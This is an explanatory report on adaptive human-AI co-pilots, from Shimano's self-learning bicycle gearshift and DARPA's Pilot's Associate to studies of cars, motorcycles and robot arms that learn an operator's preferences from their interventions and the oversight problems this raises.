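# Adaptive human-AI co-pilots: how they learn an operator's habits, share control and are kept under oversight

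## What an adaptive co-pilot is and where such systems are used

An adaptive co-pilot is an assistive system that partly controls a machine and changes its behaviour using data about one person. Engineers have pursued the idea in military cockpits since the 1980s, and related systems now exist, at least as prototypes, for cars, motorcycles and bicycles. One of the simplest is Q'AUTO, a bicycle gearshift that the Japanese component maker Shimano introduced in 2025 for city, trekking and gravel bikes without a motor. According to Shimano, a sensor in the rear hub reads speed, cadence (how fast the rider pedals) and slope, and the system changes gear automatically, one step at a time. The rider can still shift by hand at any time, and these manual shifts change when the system shifts in future.

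Shimano's system learns from presses of the shift button only while the automatic mode is on, according to *Q'AUTO*, the company's page of answers for owners. Shimano advises new owners to ride about 6 km on a flat road, pressing the button whenever the gear feels wrong, and says they will notice the benefit after that. The learned data stay in the system until the rider deletes them through a phone app. A bike without a shift button cannot learn, and its rider chooses among three presets for slow, medium and fast pedalling. According to Cyclingnews' *A sign of things to come?*, Shimano says the system can select from more than 6,500 shifting patterns based on a rider's past inputs.

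Most of the terms used for larger machines also apply here. The rider is the operator, meaning the pilot, driver or rider who uses the machine and is responsible for it. The stored data about the rider are the profile, and pressing the button to correct an automatic shift is an intervention. The system has taken over one piece of routine control, choosing the gear, while the rider still steers, brakes and pedals. Any arrangement in which operator and system both influence the machine is shared control.

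What an operator regularly does (a habit) can differ from what the operator wants the system to do (a preference). Cyclingnews gives the example of a forgetful rider who grinds along in a hard gear at very low cadence before remembering to shift. Probably few such riders would ask a machine to reproduce this habit, and Q'AUTO has hard limits that make it shift before cadence falls that low.

Kaether (2025), in *How Shimano's Q'Auto gearstick works*, tested the system for the German magazine MYBIKE and found that the rider hardly needed to shift by hand on ordinary tours. The medium preset had produced gears that felt too heavy, and the fast one suited the testers better. The result is favourable, but it is better evidence for the value of picking the right preset than for the system's learning. Kaether also points out that the system can only react, not look ahead. It cannot shift while the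 pedals are still, so a rider who coasts up to a red light will have to start again in a hard gear.

### Fixed, reactive and learning systems

Manufacturers use "adaptive" for at least three different things, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Fixed automation applies the same rules to every operator every day. One example is Sikorsky's MATRIX software, which flies a helicopter through supply, medical evacuation and reconnaissance missions. Breaking Defense's *DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It's Not A.I.)* (2018) reported that a non-pilot with 45 minutes of training had operated the aircraft for almost an hour. Sikorsky deliberately kept the software deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so that it could be certified. Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft, the source of much of the best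 evidence on machines acting against their pilots, is also fixed.

A reactive system responds to the operator's current actions or condition. Mazda describes a transmission function, Active Adaptive Shift, that adjusts the shift points to suit the road and the driver's input. Air-Guardian, an experimental flight assistant, is more ambitious and takes account of where the pilot is looking. A learning system keeps a profile of an operator and adapts to what that operator did in the past. Q'AUTO and Shimano's older automatic shifting for electric bikes both do this.

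Unlike a fixed or reactive system, a learning system will respond differently to two people with different histories, even if they operate the same machine in the same conditions, make exactly the same inputs and are in the same physical state.

O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission titled *Adaptive Automation*, define the term as a real-time change in the degree of automation in response to a changing situation. The triggers they list are a command from the operator, the operator's functional state (such as high workload or fatigue), a drop in the operator's performance, a change in the state of the plant, a particular event, or a mixture of these. None of these triggers is a record of how one person has behaved over the preceding weeks. Their finding that adaptive automation generally improved task performance therefore applies mostly to reactive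 systems. It gives some reason for optimism about learning systems, but it is not a test of them.

A separate distinction concerns who makes the change. An adaptive system changes itself; an adaptable one waits for the operator to set it. An earlier Shimano automatic gearshift was purely adaptable. Its manual, which ManualsLib's *Shift timing adjustment dial (AUTO riding mode)* reproduces, tells the rider to stop, turn a dial with eight steps, and try again if the load on the legs still feels too heavy or too light. The current electric-bike version combines both approaches. In Shimano's *Automatic Gear Shifting*, the company describes a function that learns from manual shifts alongside settings for terrain, shift timing and starting gear, all of which the rider chooses. (O'Hara and Higgins themselves use "adaptive" for both, and treat the operator's command as one more trigger.)

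Each approach has a drawback. O'Hara and Higgins note that requesting a change adds work, often when the operator's workload is already high, so operators sometimes skip the request. An unrequested change takes no such effort but can distract or disorient the operator. Oppermann (1994) tested a compromise in a spreadsheet program that could offer new menu entries and shortcuts to suit its user. Users accepted such adaptations if they controlled the timing and content, even when they did not start the change themselves. Unlike spreadsheet users, however, pilots may not have time to consider a suggestion.

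### From Pilot's Associate to the cockpit assistants of 2026

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) proposed a "Pilot's Associate" in 1983 as one of three applications meant to justify a large computing programme to Congress. Development began in 1986. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA awarded McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for an air-to-ground version and Lockheed $13.2 million for an air-to-air version. Both companies agreed to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in the coming competition to build a new fighter.

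The Pilot's Associate was a group of expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, list one for assessing the outside situation, one for assessing the state of the aircraft, one for planning tactics, one for planning the mission, and an interface to the pilot. In a Lockheed demonstration in March 1988, the software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares. The computation took 180 minutes when it should have taken 30.

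Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop of the American, British and German air forces, includes a paper by members of the programme that describes how far the design was adaptive. Before a mission, pilots used a planning tool to set which tasks they would keep and which the software would take at each stage. This part of the design was adaptable. During the flight, the software was to take on tasks according to the pilot's workload, within what the pilot had authorised, so this part was reactive. Nothing in the design learned from one pilot over time. The workshop's executive summary explains that the pilot would have to do the adapting for the near future, "since there are currently no AI systems that truly learn".

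The programme's members wanted the system to suit individuals, because they thought pilots would otherwise switch it off. But air forces standardise their procedures, and according to the paper, squadrons or flights would probably do most of the tailoring, rather than individual pilots. The paper left open how much tailoring to allow, and by its own account schedule and cost were deciding the matter more than design philosophy was.

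A better argument for adapting to the person came from France, where Dassault Aviation and its research partners spent four years studying how fighter pilots planned and flew low-level missions. The study was a basis for an "Electronic Copilot" that would propose decisions and leave the pilot free to reject them. Pilots with the same mission order planned substantially different routes. Novices chose large, easily recognised navigation points and accepted longer flights to reach them, while experts used smaller points and had more to choose from. Near the target, experts ignored the aircraft's guidance for 10 to 30 seconds to get back to their planned approach, whereas novices followed the guidance straight to the target. The researchers concluded that an assistant should adjust its solutions to the pilot's level of qualification. Advice that suits an expert may be no use to a beginner, which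 is still the basic case for keeping a profile of the operator.

Pilot's Associate never reached an operational cockpit. The software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the resulting geometry, and its separate expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. In a 1991 assessment quoted by the Good Science Project, Banks and Lizza wrote that there was too little research in some areas, including techniques for modelling the pilot, to carry out the original vision. They also wrote that verifying such software was becoming a problem. The programme ran until 1992, according to *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009).

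The US Army's successor, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, got further. This $80 million programme for attack and scout helicopters included a module that inferred what the crew was trying to do. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes how the software held a model of every task the crew could perform and compared the pilots' actions with the mission plan. If the crew began evasive manoeuvres and turned their weapons, it inferred that they had met a threat, even one the sensors could not detect, and rearranged the displays to suit. Four illuminated buttons showed the crew the current tasks it had inferred, and pilots could press a button to correct it. Pilots' preferences were entered in a database before the mission, so the system reacted to intent in the moment but did not learn from its crew.

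Eight pilots in four crews tried the associate in a full-mission simulator in early 1998. On a standard scale, they rated their workload at an average of 57 points with advanced conventional automation and 46 with the associate. They reported correcting its display choices between "seldom" and "now and then". It sometimes inferred that they were reacting to a threat when they meant to fly past it. Even so, all eight left every display function on during their full missions, though they were free to turn any of them off.

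This is an encouraging sign of pilot acceptance, but the simulation was narrow in scope. It left out the allocation of tasks between crew and machine for lack of time and money, and the inference of intent covered only one task, responding to an unexpected threat. The assistant the pilots accepted mainly managed their screens, and they might have been less forgiving of one that moved the controls. A prototype Apache then flew more than 91 test sorties over two months, and Lopez reported in Flight International that the Army planned to fit the system to upgraded Apaches.

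Later projects were more directly involved in controlling the aircraft, but most were no more tailored to the individual pilot. Boeing (2012) flew a small helicopter seven times in Arizona with flight controls that adapted to the flight condition, the environment and "even pilot intent", and that gave the pilot cues through forces on the control sticks. By 2025 the defence company Leidos was working with the US Air Force to test AlphaMosaic, software that uses several cooperating AI agents. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) calls it a close parallel to Pilot's Associate, built with newer technology.

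Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reported that at the end of 2025, Air Force test pilots gave an AI control of the experimental X-62A jet to evade a simulated missile. The flight relied on a lot of machine learning, and Aerospace America describes engineers running dozens of candidate agents through simplified, randomised missile scenarios in simulation. An agent of this kind has learned how to dodge a missile but not how a particular pilot likes to fly.

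### What current products learn

Advertising for civil aircraft products often suggests more learning than the products have been shown to do. In October 2026 SyberJet, an American maker of light business jets, announced an AI assistant called SyberPilot. *SyberJet Unveils AI-Assisted Cockpit System* (Ryan, 2026) quotes a company test pilot promising automation "designed to anticipate the needs of the pilot". That could mean learning from an individual pilot, but it could equally mean a fixed rule that brings up the landing checklist at the right altitude, and the announcement does not specify which. SyberPilot is still in development, and the company plans to begin flight tests of the avionics in 2027 and to certify the aircraft in 2032.

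*AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) identified more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products. The three it focuses on deal with maintenance records, virtual safety-pilot assistance with autonomous flight as a later aim, and camera-based hazard detection. None of these functions depends on one pilot's habits. None of the aircraft systems above has publicly been shown to learn from its pilot while controlling an aircraft, although someone may be developing one that does.

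Motorcycles are similar, with one partial exception. Corsedimoto's *AI in the saddle* (2025), a trade-press survey that gives few sources, has a headline about motorcycles that "learn your riding style". Its production example is the electric motorcycle maker Zero, whose system learns how a rider rides in order to estimate range and suggest charging cycles. If the account is right, the system does learn from an individual, but it does not use what it learns to control the throttle or the brakes, so it is not an adaptive co-pilot. The survey does not claim that the other production features it describes learn from the rider. Ducati's adaptive cruise control follows the traffic ahead, the Verge TS Ultra warns of vehicles around it, and Kawasaki's voice recognition filters out wind and engine noise.

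The more striking machines are prototypes. Corsedimoto includes BMW's Active Assist, which reportedly learns trajectories and makes suggestions through vibration or resistance, and Yamaha's MOTOROiD 2, which balances itself and recognises its rider, though that is not the same as learning how the rider likes to corner. Honda's Riding Assist is the best documented, because the company has published an unusually frank account of its problems. Riding Assist keeps a motorcycle upright at low speed and at a standstill, using the bike's current motion rather than a profile of the rider. Honda says in *Seeking a Motorcycle with No Concerns About Falling* that the system is still under development and that it has made no decision on mass production.

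In this group, only the bicycle gearshifts both learn from an individual and use what they learn to control something. This is a modest application for the technology after four decades, but perhaps a sensible one, since being in the wrong gear for a few seconds does little harm.

### Interventions, overrides and the oversight problem

An override is any case in which the system blocks, replaces or acts against the operator's input. In an intervention, the operator corrects the system or takes control from it. Honda's first prototype, from 2017, sometimes overrode the rider by straightening the motorcycle when the rider leaned it to turn. Honda's second version, from 2021, reduces this conflict by acting only when it calculates from the angle and speed of the bike's roll that the risk of falling is high.

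Other sources use confusing terminology. Kaether and Cyclingnews both describe the rider as overriding the gearshift, and Miller and Hannen count how often pilots "override" the software, although all of these are interventions. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) uses "pilot interventions" only for actions against a threat or an undesired state of the aircraft. The wider sense is more useful for systems that learn, because a rider who presses the button just because the gear feels heavy also corrects the system and gives it data.

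A co-pilot's sensor data are not always enough to distinguish assisting the operator from overriding them. Q'AUTO shifts automatically when cadence falls to a hard limit. This overrides a rider who is holding the hard gear on purpose, but not one who has forgotten to shift, and speed, cadence and slope may be identical in both cases. Honda reports the same difficulty in a setting where it matters more. Its engineers cannot yet reliably determine whether a slight tilt comes from the rider's intention to turn or from a bump in the road.

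An operator who corrects an adaptive co-pilot is both supervising it and supplying its training data. On a Q'AUTO bike, for example, a button press in automatic mode corrects a bad shift and teaches the system. As the profile improves, the rider should need the buttons "less and less", as Cyclingnews puts it. But Shimano states that the system learns nothing when the rider doesn't use them. Button presses are the only supervision the system can register, so if the rider stops making them, the profile stays the same even if the rider's fitness, route or taste changes.

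Fewer corrections sometimes mean a better system, but they can also mean that the rider has adapted to the machine. In Kaether's test, the automatic shifting took "some getting used to", and Kaether advises riders to pedal lightly while braking so that the system can find a low gear before they stop. A rider who follows this advice will press the button less often. So will a rider who is tired, distracted or resigned to a slightly wrong gear. From the data alone, all these riders look satisfied. Kaether liked the automatic mode enough to imagine the bike without a shift lever, which would make it cheaper but also remove the learning altogether.

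The designers of Pilot's Associate saw part of this problem in 1990. Their first principle was "The pilot is in charge", and they also required the software to monitor the pilot, "not the other way around", reasoning that people are badly suited to watching machines. That was a reasonable view of human attention, but it is harder to defend once the software learns from the pilot, because somebody then has to notice when it has learned the wrong thing. The pilot is best placed to do this, but the system has been reducing the pilot's need to pay attention.

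## Learning an operator's preferences from their actions

An adaptive co-pilot can learn an operator's preferences from the settings they choose, how they handle the machine without help, and how they intervene when the system is in control. Shimano's bicycle gearshift combines presets with interventions. All three sources can mislead. Settings are coarse, and manual operation includes habits that the operator may not want a machine to copy. An intervention shows that something was wrong, but often not what the operator wanted instead. Most of the research concerns cars, and much of it takes place in simulators.

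### Settings and instructions

A setting is the most direct way to express a preference, if its meaning is clear. *STAGE* (2026) describes a driving model that lets the user set its aggressiveness on a continuous scale. The argument for a scale is that a request such as "drive a bit faster" has no precise definition, so the result depends on the model and the traffic. *Drive My Way* (2026) combines such requests with what the model has learned about a person's long-term preferences. In its user study, evaluators noticed higher speeds and shorter following distances after aggressive instructions, and smoother driving with larger margins after conservative ones.

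A single scale is probably too crude for most people, because their preferences vary from place to place. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier recordings of commutes in which drivers consistently corrected their cruise control in a few particular curves but not in similar ones. A single slider can't capture this pattern, and few drivers would want to set one for every curve. These limits explain the interest in systems that infer preferences from what the operator already does.

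### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Imitation learning is the simpler way to use a recording. The engineer collects pairs of situations and actions (such as a 30 m gap at 80 km/h and a light press on the brake) and trains a model to produce the same action in the same situation. Its well-known weakness is that small errors add up. A model that drifts slightly towards the lane edge soon reaches a position the human driver was never in, so the recording contains no example of how to recover. One remedy is to let the model drive, have an expert correct it in these new situations, add the corrections to the data and retrain. This works less well with ordinary drivers because their corrections are inconsistent.

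Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the objective that would explain the recorded behaviour. Suppose a driver chooses a following distance by balancing the time lost by hanging back against the discomfort of being close to the car in front. The algorithm assigns an initial weight to each factor, computes how someone with those weights would drive, compares the result with the recording, and adjusts the weights until the two match. The advantage over plain imitation is that an objective can also guide the car in situations the driver never demonstrated.

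The disadvantage is that the answer depends on assumptions about the driver. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, note that such methods are easy to interpret but perform only as well as their model of the person. If a driver follows too closely out of inattention, an algorithm designed for deliberate choices will infer a preference for short gaps. More than one objective can also explain the same behaviour. In the example above, doubling both weights would not change how the driver should act.

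Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, measured a similar ambiguity in a related method that infers a steering controller's settings instead of an objective. They recorded two drivers in a simulator on 19 combinations of speed and curve, fitted the controller to 16 and kept the other three for testing. The controller represents a driver by a look-ahead distance, which is how far along the path the steering aims, and a preferred offset from the lane centre. This offset is a + bκ, where κ is the road's curvature and a and b are specific to the driver.

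For the first driver, many pairs of a and b fitted the recordings almost equally well, because a larger b can make up for a smaller a. The plausible range for a alone was 0.16 m wide, but the range for the resulting position in the lane was only 0.05 to 0.08 m wide, so the position was much better determined than a and b themselves. The two drivers also clearly differed in how far ahead they aimed. At 70 km/h, the first aimed about 21 m ahead and the second about 10 m, which makes the second driver's steering more responsive.

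Several candidate controllers could fit the same driver, so Kim and colleagues favoured the safer ones by penalising any that came within 25 cm of the lane boundary. For the first driver, the penalty increased the controller's margin on two fast curves from about 22 cm to 27 and 28 cm, and hardly changed the fit to the recordings.

Their main test of personalisation was how closely the controller reproduced each driver's paths. Schwager and colleagues say this is the usual test in the field. The test is good only if drivers want the car to drive as they do.

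### Whether people want a car to drive as they do

There are reasons to expect drivers to prefer an automated car that drives as they do. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, start from a theory that each driver tries to stay within personal comfort zones, such as a minimum gap to other cars. An unfamiliar driving style might violate these. They add that operators may find it easier to take over from a car that has been driving in their own style, because it will hand back control at a speed they can manage. They also cite several experiments in which people preferred or trusted a style that matched their own.

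In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the assumption with 15 students. The students first drove a simulator through several traffic situations. In a later session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations, driven in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that nobody would recognise their own drive by its quirks.

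Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. On average, their participants preferred a more defensive style than their own. But in each situation, 80% to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, and 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The preferred style correlated strongly with the style participants thought was theirs (0.86), which correlated only moderately with how they actually drove (0.40).

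The second finding is more convincing than the first. Nine of the 15 participants preferred a different style from their own in at least one of the four situations, while the other six preferred their own style in all four. The difference in defensiveness between participants' preferred and own styles was statistically significant in only two situations. In another, changing lanes around a slowing car, participants on average chose a less defensive style than their own. While watching a replay of their own driving, one participant complained that the car had left more room than they would have.

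Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, ran a larger test in a simulator with a moving platform. Of the 42 participants, 10 dropped out because of motion sickness. The other 32 rode along a rural road, in dry weather and in rain, with four driving styles: passive, sporty, strictly lane-centred, and a replay of their own driving. They felt most relaxed with the passive style, followed by the lane-centred one, their own, and the sporty one. Only 18% clearly recognised their own driving in the replay, and 23% saw no similarity.

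This is fairly strong evidence against simply copying how a person drives, though the passive style differed from the replays in several ways. It cut corners less, accelerated more gently and moved further away from oncoming traffic, and any of these could explain its appeal. Half of the participants had never used a driving simulator before. Some of them may have disliked the replay because they drove clumsily in the simulator, and would have preferred a copy of how they drive their own car.

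Explicit settings avoid the problem of replays. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 14 people drive a simulated motorway by hand and then adjust an automated car until they liked it. They settled on automated driving that was slower and smoother than their own, kept longer distances and stayed closer to the middle of the lane. Some of these differences, such as the lane position, may come from the software rather than the participants' choices, because lane position was not among the settings the researchers list and a computer holds a steadier line than most people whatever the settings. The lower speeds and longer distances are better evidence of what people wanted.

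Questionnaire results are similar but less clear-cut. Delmas and colleagues asked 103 people to read short driving scenarios and state how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to drive. Overall, people wanted the car to drive slightly slower than they would. The difference was clear among people with little trust in automated cars and nearly absent among those with the most trust. If trust causes this difference, a cautious profile that suits new owners may feel slow once they trust the car more. But the study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's preference changes.

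Some people may want a car that drives faster than they do. Delmas and colleagues cite an experiment in which older participants preferred an unfamiliar style that was quicker than their own driving, which had slowed with age. A close match to the driver's own style may also matter less than researchers assumed. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing*, drivers preferred the more automated of two systems even though its lane changes were quite different from their own, apparently because they liked not having to intervene.

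The experiments in which people experienced or adjusted the driving themselves suggest that many want a car to drive somewhat more cautiously than they do, but their preferences vary too much for a fixed correction such as "the driver's own speed minus 5%". A person's manual driving is therefore a reasonable first guess at how they want to be driven, especially for capturing differences between people, but a poor final target. The operator's responses while the system is driving are a better source, because they are reactions to being driven.

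### How the Porsche algorithm learns a speed profile

Schwager and colleagues, most of whom work at Porsche, built a system on this principle by extending a predictive cruise control already in production. The existing version controls speed while the driver steers. It uses map data to slow down for curves and reduced speed limits, and by default it never exceeds the limit. If the driver presses the accelerator, the driver controls the speed until releasing the pedal. If the driver brakes, the system switches off until the driver turns it back on. This is traded control, because only one party controls the speed at a time. The driver can also use a lever to raise or lower the set speed, for example by 5 km/h.

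The production version responds to these inputs but doesn't record them, so a driver who dislikes its speed in a certain bend has to correct it there every day. The experimental version stores a speed for each point along the route and updates these speeds after each drive.

Copying a driver's actions exactly would give poor results, because people react late and overcorrect. Schwager and colleagues describe a real drive in which the car slowed for two successive speed limits and the driver pressed the accelerator four times. The driver later explained that they would have preferred to slow down later and more smoothly, but an exact copy would have reproduced the four bursts of acceleration.

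The algorithm instead uses five steps to estimate what the driver wanted. For example, a driver might press the accelerator from the 100 m mark to the 160 m mark on a road where the system drives at 70 km/h.

1. **Stretch.** The driver must have been dissatisfied before pressing the pedal, so the algorithm makes the intervention start earlier. Every recorded point at distance d moves to d − 0.5 × (160 − d), where 0.5 is the stretch factor. The start moves from 100 m to 70 m, the midpoint from 130 m to 115 m, and the end stays at 160 m.
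2. **Align.** The stretched intervention now begins at a place where the car may have had a different speed. The algorithm adds the difference at the new starting point and reduces this correction steadily to zero at the end. If the car was doing 76 km/h at 70 m and 70 km/h at 100 m, it adds 6 km/h at the start, 3 km/h halfway and nothing at 160 m. On a stretch of constant speed there is nothing to add.
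3. **Average.** At each point the new speed is the mean of the system's speed and the driver's adjusted speed.
4. **Smooth.** A filter (a second-order Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits short parabolas to neighbouring points) removes the remaining jerks.
5. **Repeat.** The result becomes the system's own speed profile for the next drive, and the driver can correct it again.

The stretch can move the start back by no more than the distance covered in 3 seconds, so that a long press doesn't apply to too much of the road before it. At 70 km/h this is about 58 m, so the 30 m shift in the example is allowed. At a steady speed, the limit affects only interventions longer than 6 seconds. The algorithm also reduces the stretch factor near sharp curves. The researchers chose the factor of 0.5 by judgement after looking at data from earlier studies, not by deriving it from a model of human reaction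 times.

The averaging step determines how fast the system learns. If the driver in the example wants 80 km/h and accelerates to exactly that speed on every drive, the profile speed rises from 70 to 75, then to 77.5, then to 78.75 km/h. The gap halves each time, so after n drives the profile speed is 80 − 10/2ⁿ. The system averages because drivers may overreact, and a driver who accelerates to 90 km/h gets the desired 80 after a single drive.

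In practice the sequence will often stop early. A driver who wants 80 km/h but doesn't mind being 3 km/h short will leave the system alone once it reaches 77.5. The algorithm therefore finds a speed the driver no longer bothers to correct, which is close to the preferred speed but not necessarily equal to it. It will also tend to stop on the side it started from, so the same driver in a car that began at 90 km/h would end up at 82.5. The manufacturer's default therefore affects every profile, though only slightly if drivers are particular about their speed.

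When the driver changes the speed with the lever, the system copies the change without averaging. It applies the change to the whole section of road if the driver made it shortly after a new speed limit. This seems right, since the lever, unlike the accelerator, lets the driver specify an exact speed, such as 75 km/h.

### What the simulator study found

The researchers tested the system on 43 people who regularly use driver assistance. Each drove a 4.5 km rural road in a simulator with a moving platform, which took about three and a half minutes per drive. After two practice drives, they drove three times with the ordinary system, correcting it as they liked on the first two and leaving it alone on the third. They then did the same with the adaptive system, which started with a profile learned from the second drive with the ordinary system and updated that profile after every drive.

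General satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 on a scale of 1 to 5. Of the 43 participants, 34 rated the adaptive system higher than the ordinary one, six rated it lower and three rated the two equally. Satisfaction with the speed improved more, from 3.06 to 4.14, and only three people preferred the ordinary system's speeds. General satisfaction may have risen less because several participants liked the new speeds but marked the system down because they weren't told what it was doing.

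The share of driving time under intervention, which includes both pedal presses and time with a changed set speed active, fell from 54.68% to 22.97%. The set-speed share fell from 39.76% to 12.42%, but the adaptive system carries set-speed changes over to the next drive, where the researchers no longer counted them as interventions. Simply remembering the driver's lever inputs could therefore have produced much of this drop. The share of time on the pedals fell by almost half, from 22.32% to 12.04%, and is the better measure of the stretching and averaging. For one driver whose profile the paper shows, a single correction was enough on most of the road, but two places where the speed limit rises needed several.

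The size of these effects and the agreement among participants make it likely that people did prefer the adaptive system. It is harder to tell how much of that preference was due to the system's learning. Every participant used the ordinary system first, because the adaptive one needed their interventions to learn from. They had therefore already driven the same road five times when they started using the adaptive system, and may have been more relaxed or tired of correcting the car. They also knew that the systems were supposed to adjust to their preferences in some way, so a first system that ignored every correction may have looked broken. Having a third of the participants drive the ordinary system in both halves of the session would have shown how much ratings and interventions change with practice alone.

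The study also did not compare the personalised system with one retuned the same way for everyone, or with one using another person's learned profile. The ordinary system is cautious, and if most participants wanted it to be quicker in the same places, a single new setting might have pleased them nearly as much. Without one of these comparisons, we cannot tell whether the personalisation matters.

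The researchers kept the whole session to an hour to limit motion sickness and hold people's attention, so the study covers two updates during use, on an unchanging road. Participants were still intervening for nearly a quarter of the time, and it is unclear whether this would have continued to fall. On a real commute, the right speed also depends on rain, traffic and whether the driver is late, and a profile based only on location would average over these. The algorithm learned from every intervention without checking it, so accidental presses and speeds above the limit could enter the profile.

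The researchers recruited participants from various departments within their own organization. Colleagues may be kinder to a new system than customers would be, particularly if they can guess which of the two systems is new, and many participants worked out how it functioned. This is less of a concern for the interventions than for the ratings, because people press the accelerator when the car feels slow, and politeness is less likely to influence that. All the participants were used to driver assistance, so the study gives little indication of how first-time users would react.

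### What one driver's overtakes can show

*Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (Xu, Adouane and colleagues, 2026), which Renault partly funded, studied only one driver, but on real roads. It looked at overtaking with adaptive cruise control, where the driver steers out and the car often accelerates too gently. The "overrides" are the driver's presses of the accelerator, so they are interventions. The driver, an experienced motorway commuter with what the researchers call a dynamic style, made three round trips in a Renault Austral on a French motorway with little traffic. On the first trip, the driver had to accept whatever the cruise control did. On the second, the driver drove without cruise control, and on the third, the driver used it and could press the accelerator at will.

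The trips contained 223 overtakes. The researchers used 140 of them for the model, 88 from manual driving and 52 in which the driver had intervened. They left out every overtake in which the cruise control had acted alone, reasoning that only an active pedal shows what the driver wants. This is debatable for the third trip, because a driver who is free to intervene and does nothing is probably fairly content. A model trained without these cases may learn to accelerate when the driver would have been happy without it. The manual overtakes reduce this risk, since 61 of the 88 involved almost no acceleration.

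The method works in three stages. First, an algorithm groups the recorded accelerations by shape. It found three profiles: strong, moderate and almost flat. Next, a classifier predicts which profile the driver will want from 11 measurements taken before the manoeuvre, such as current speed, distance to the car in front and how far the car is below its target speed. Finally, a neural network adjusts the chosen profile to the situation. The researchers preferred this to predicting the acceleration in a single step, because one model trained on both gentle and hard overtakes tends to produce an intermediate acceleration that the driver never uses.

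The classifier chose the right profile for 25 of the 28 test overtakes (89.29%), which were a fifth of the full set of 140. Two more mistakes would have lowered its accuracy to 82%, but that is still much better than the 46% from always guessing the most common profile. The final adjustment reduced the average error by only about 5%. For overtakes with an intervention, the predicted acceleration was off by 0.03 m/s² on average, about a fifth of the strong profile's peak.

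Xu and colleagues then applied the model to situations from the first trip in which the driver would probably have intervened if allowed. The predicted acceleration started earlier than the cruise control's and was closer to the driver's own in similar situations on the third trip, with less jerk than either the cruise control or the driver. But the car never drove this way, so the driver couldn't rate the new behaviour and might have intervened again if it had. The researchers have started a simulator study to test this.

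Studying a single driver makes some sense for a system meant to fit one person. The study shows that a few hours of motorway driving can contain a regular pattern and that a fairly simple model can learn it. This driver intervened mostly when stuck close behind a slower car and well below the desired speed. But almost anyone might want to accelerate in that situation, so without a second driver for comparison, the study can't show whether the model learned this driver's preferences or a general defect of the cruise control. More than half of the training data also come from manual driving, so the method partly relies on the assumption that people want to be driven the way they drive.

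### A robot arm that learns after every use

Research on assistive robot arms has gone further in testing whether learning itself improves the help a system gives. *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes ILSA, a system for robot arms that people with disabilities can mount on a wheelchair. The user pushes joysticks to move the robot's hand in three directions, and ILSA works out the full movement, including how to turn the hand. If its planned movement points more than 60 degrees away from the user's command, the arm pauses briefly, then follows the user if they keep pushing the same way. After each completed task, ILSA retrains on what happened.

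ILSA starts with 50 simple simulated movements per task, none of which include obstacles. In one test the user had to take a cup of cereal from under a shelf and pour it into a bowl on top. At first the arm rose straight into the shelf, and the user had to push it down and around. ILSA replaces this whole episode with a straight line from the point where its faulty movement began to the point where the user let it continue, because a system that imitated the recording would learn to go up, hit the shelf and come down again. As in the Porsche algorithm, the correction reaches back to before the operator reacted.

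Correcting the recordings appears to matter. In a preliminary test, one researcher repeated the experiment five times, and the average time for the task fell from 55.2 to 35.6 seconds over four attempts. When the system learned from uncorrected recordings, it improved less over the next two attempts and its times varied more. Learning from so little data can also make the system forget what it knew. ILSA therefore keeps training on the original simulated movements alongside the new ones, and changes only one part of its neural network. Versions without these precautions did badly when the objects were in unfamiliar positions.

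Twenty people with no experience of controlling robots then took part in the main study. Ten used ILSA and ten used a fixed version that did not learn beyond its initial training, and everyone also did the tasks with the joysticks alone. With ILSA, the average time for the cereal task fell from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds, and for putting a pill bottle into a drawer from 82.0 to 52.7 seconds. People get faster with practice on any system, but by the fourth attempt the ILSA group was significantly faster than the fixed-version group on both tasks. This comparison, which the Porsche study lacks, makes ILSA the clearest demonstration here that an assistant can improve by learning from its user.

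ILSA, however, mainly learned where the shelf and the drawer were. That knowledge would probably help the next user just as much, unlike one driver's preference for taking a bend at 80 km/h. An assistant can also be useful without learning. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined users' commands with those of a pretrained robot model that stayed the same throughout. On a real robot arm, people completed up to 77.4% of tasks this way, compared with 34.5% when they controlled the arm alone and 8.3% when the model controlled it alone.

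## Checking what the system has learned

A system that learns from every intervention will learn from some that it should ignore. An operator may press a pedal by accident, be in a hurry one morning or ask for an illegal speed, or someone else may be driving. Designers need rules for which interventions may change the profile, and by how much. Operators also gradually get used to the system, so their later behaviour partly reflects what it has been doing. Rules that catch bad data don't solve this problem.

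### Whether the action was meant as feedback

In the Porsche simulator study, Schwager and colleagues skipped this check because the cruise control was designed to handle every situation on the simulated road. Drivers who intervened by accident found it difficult and irritating to undo what the car had learned as a result.

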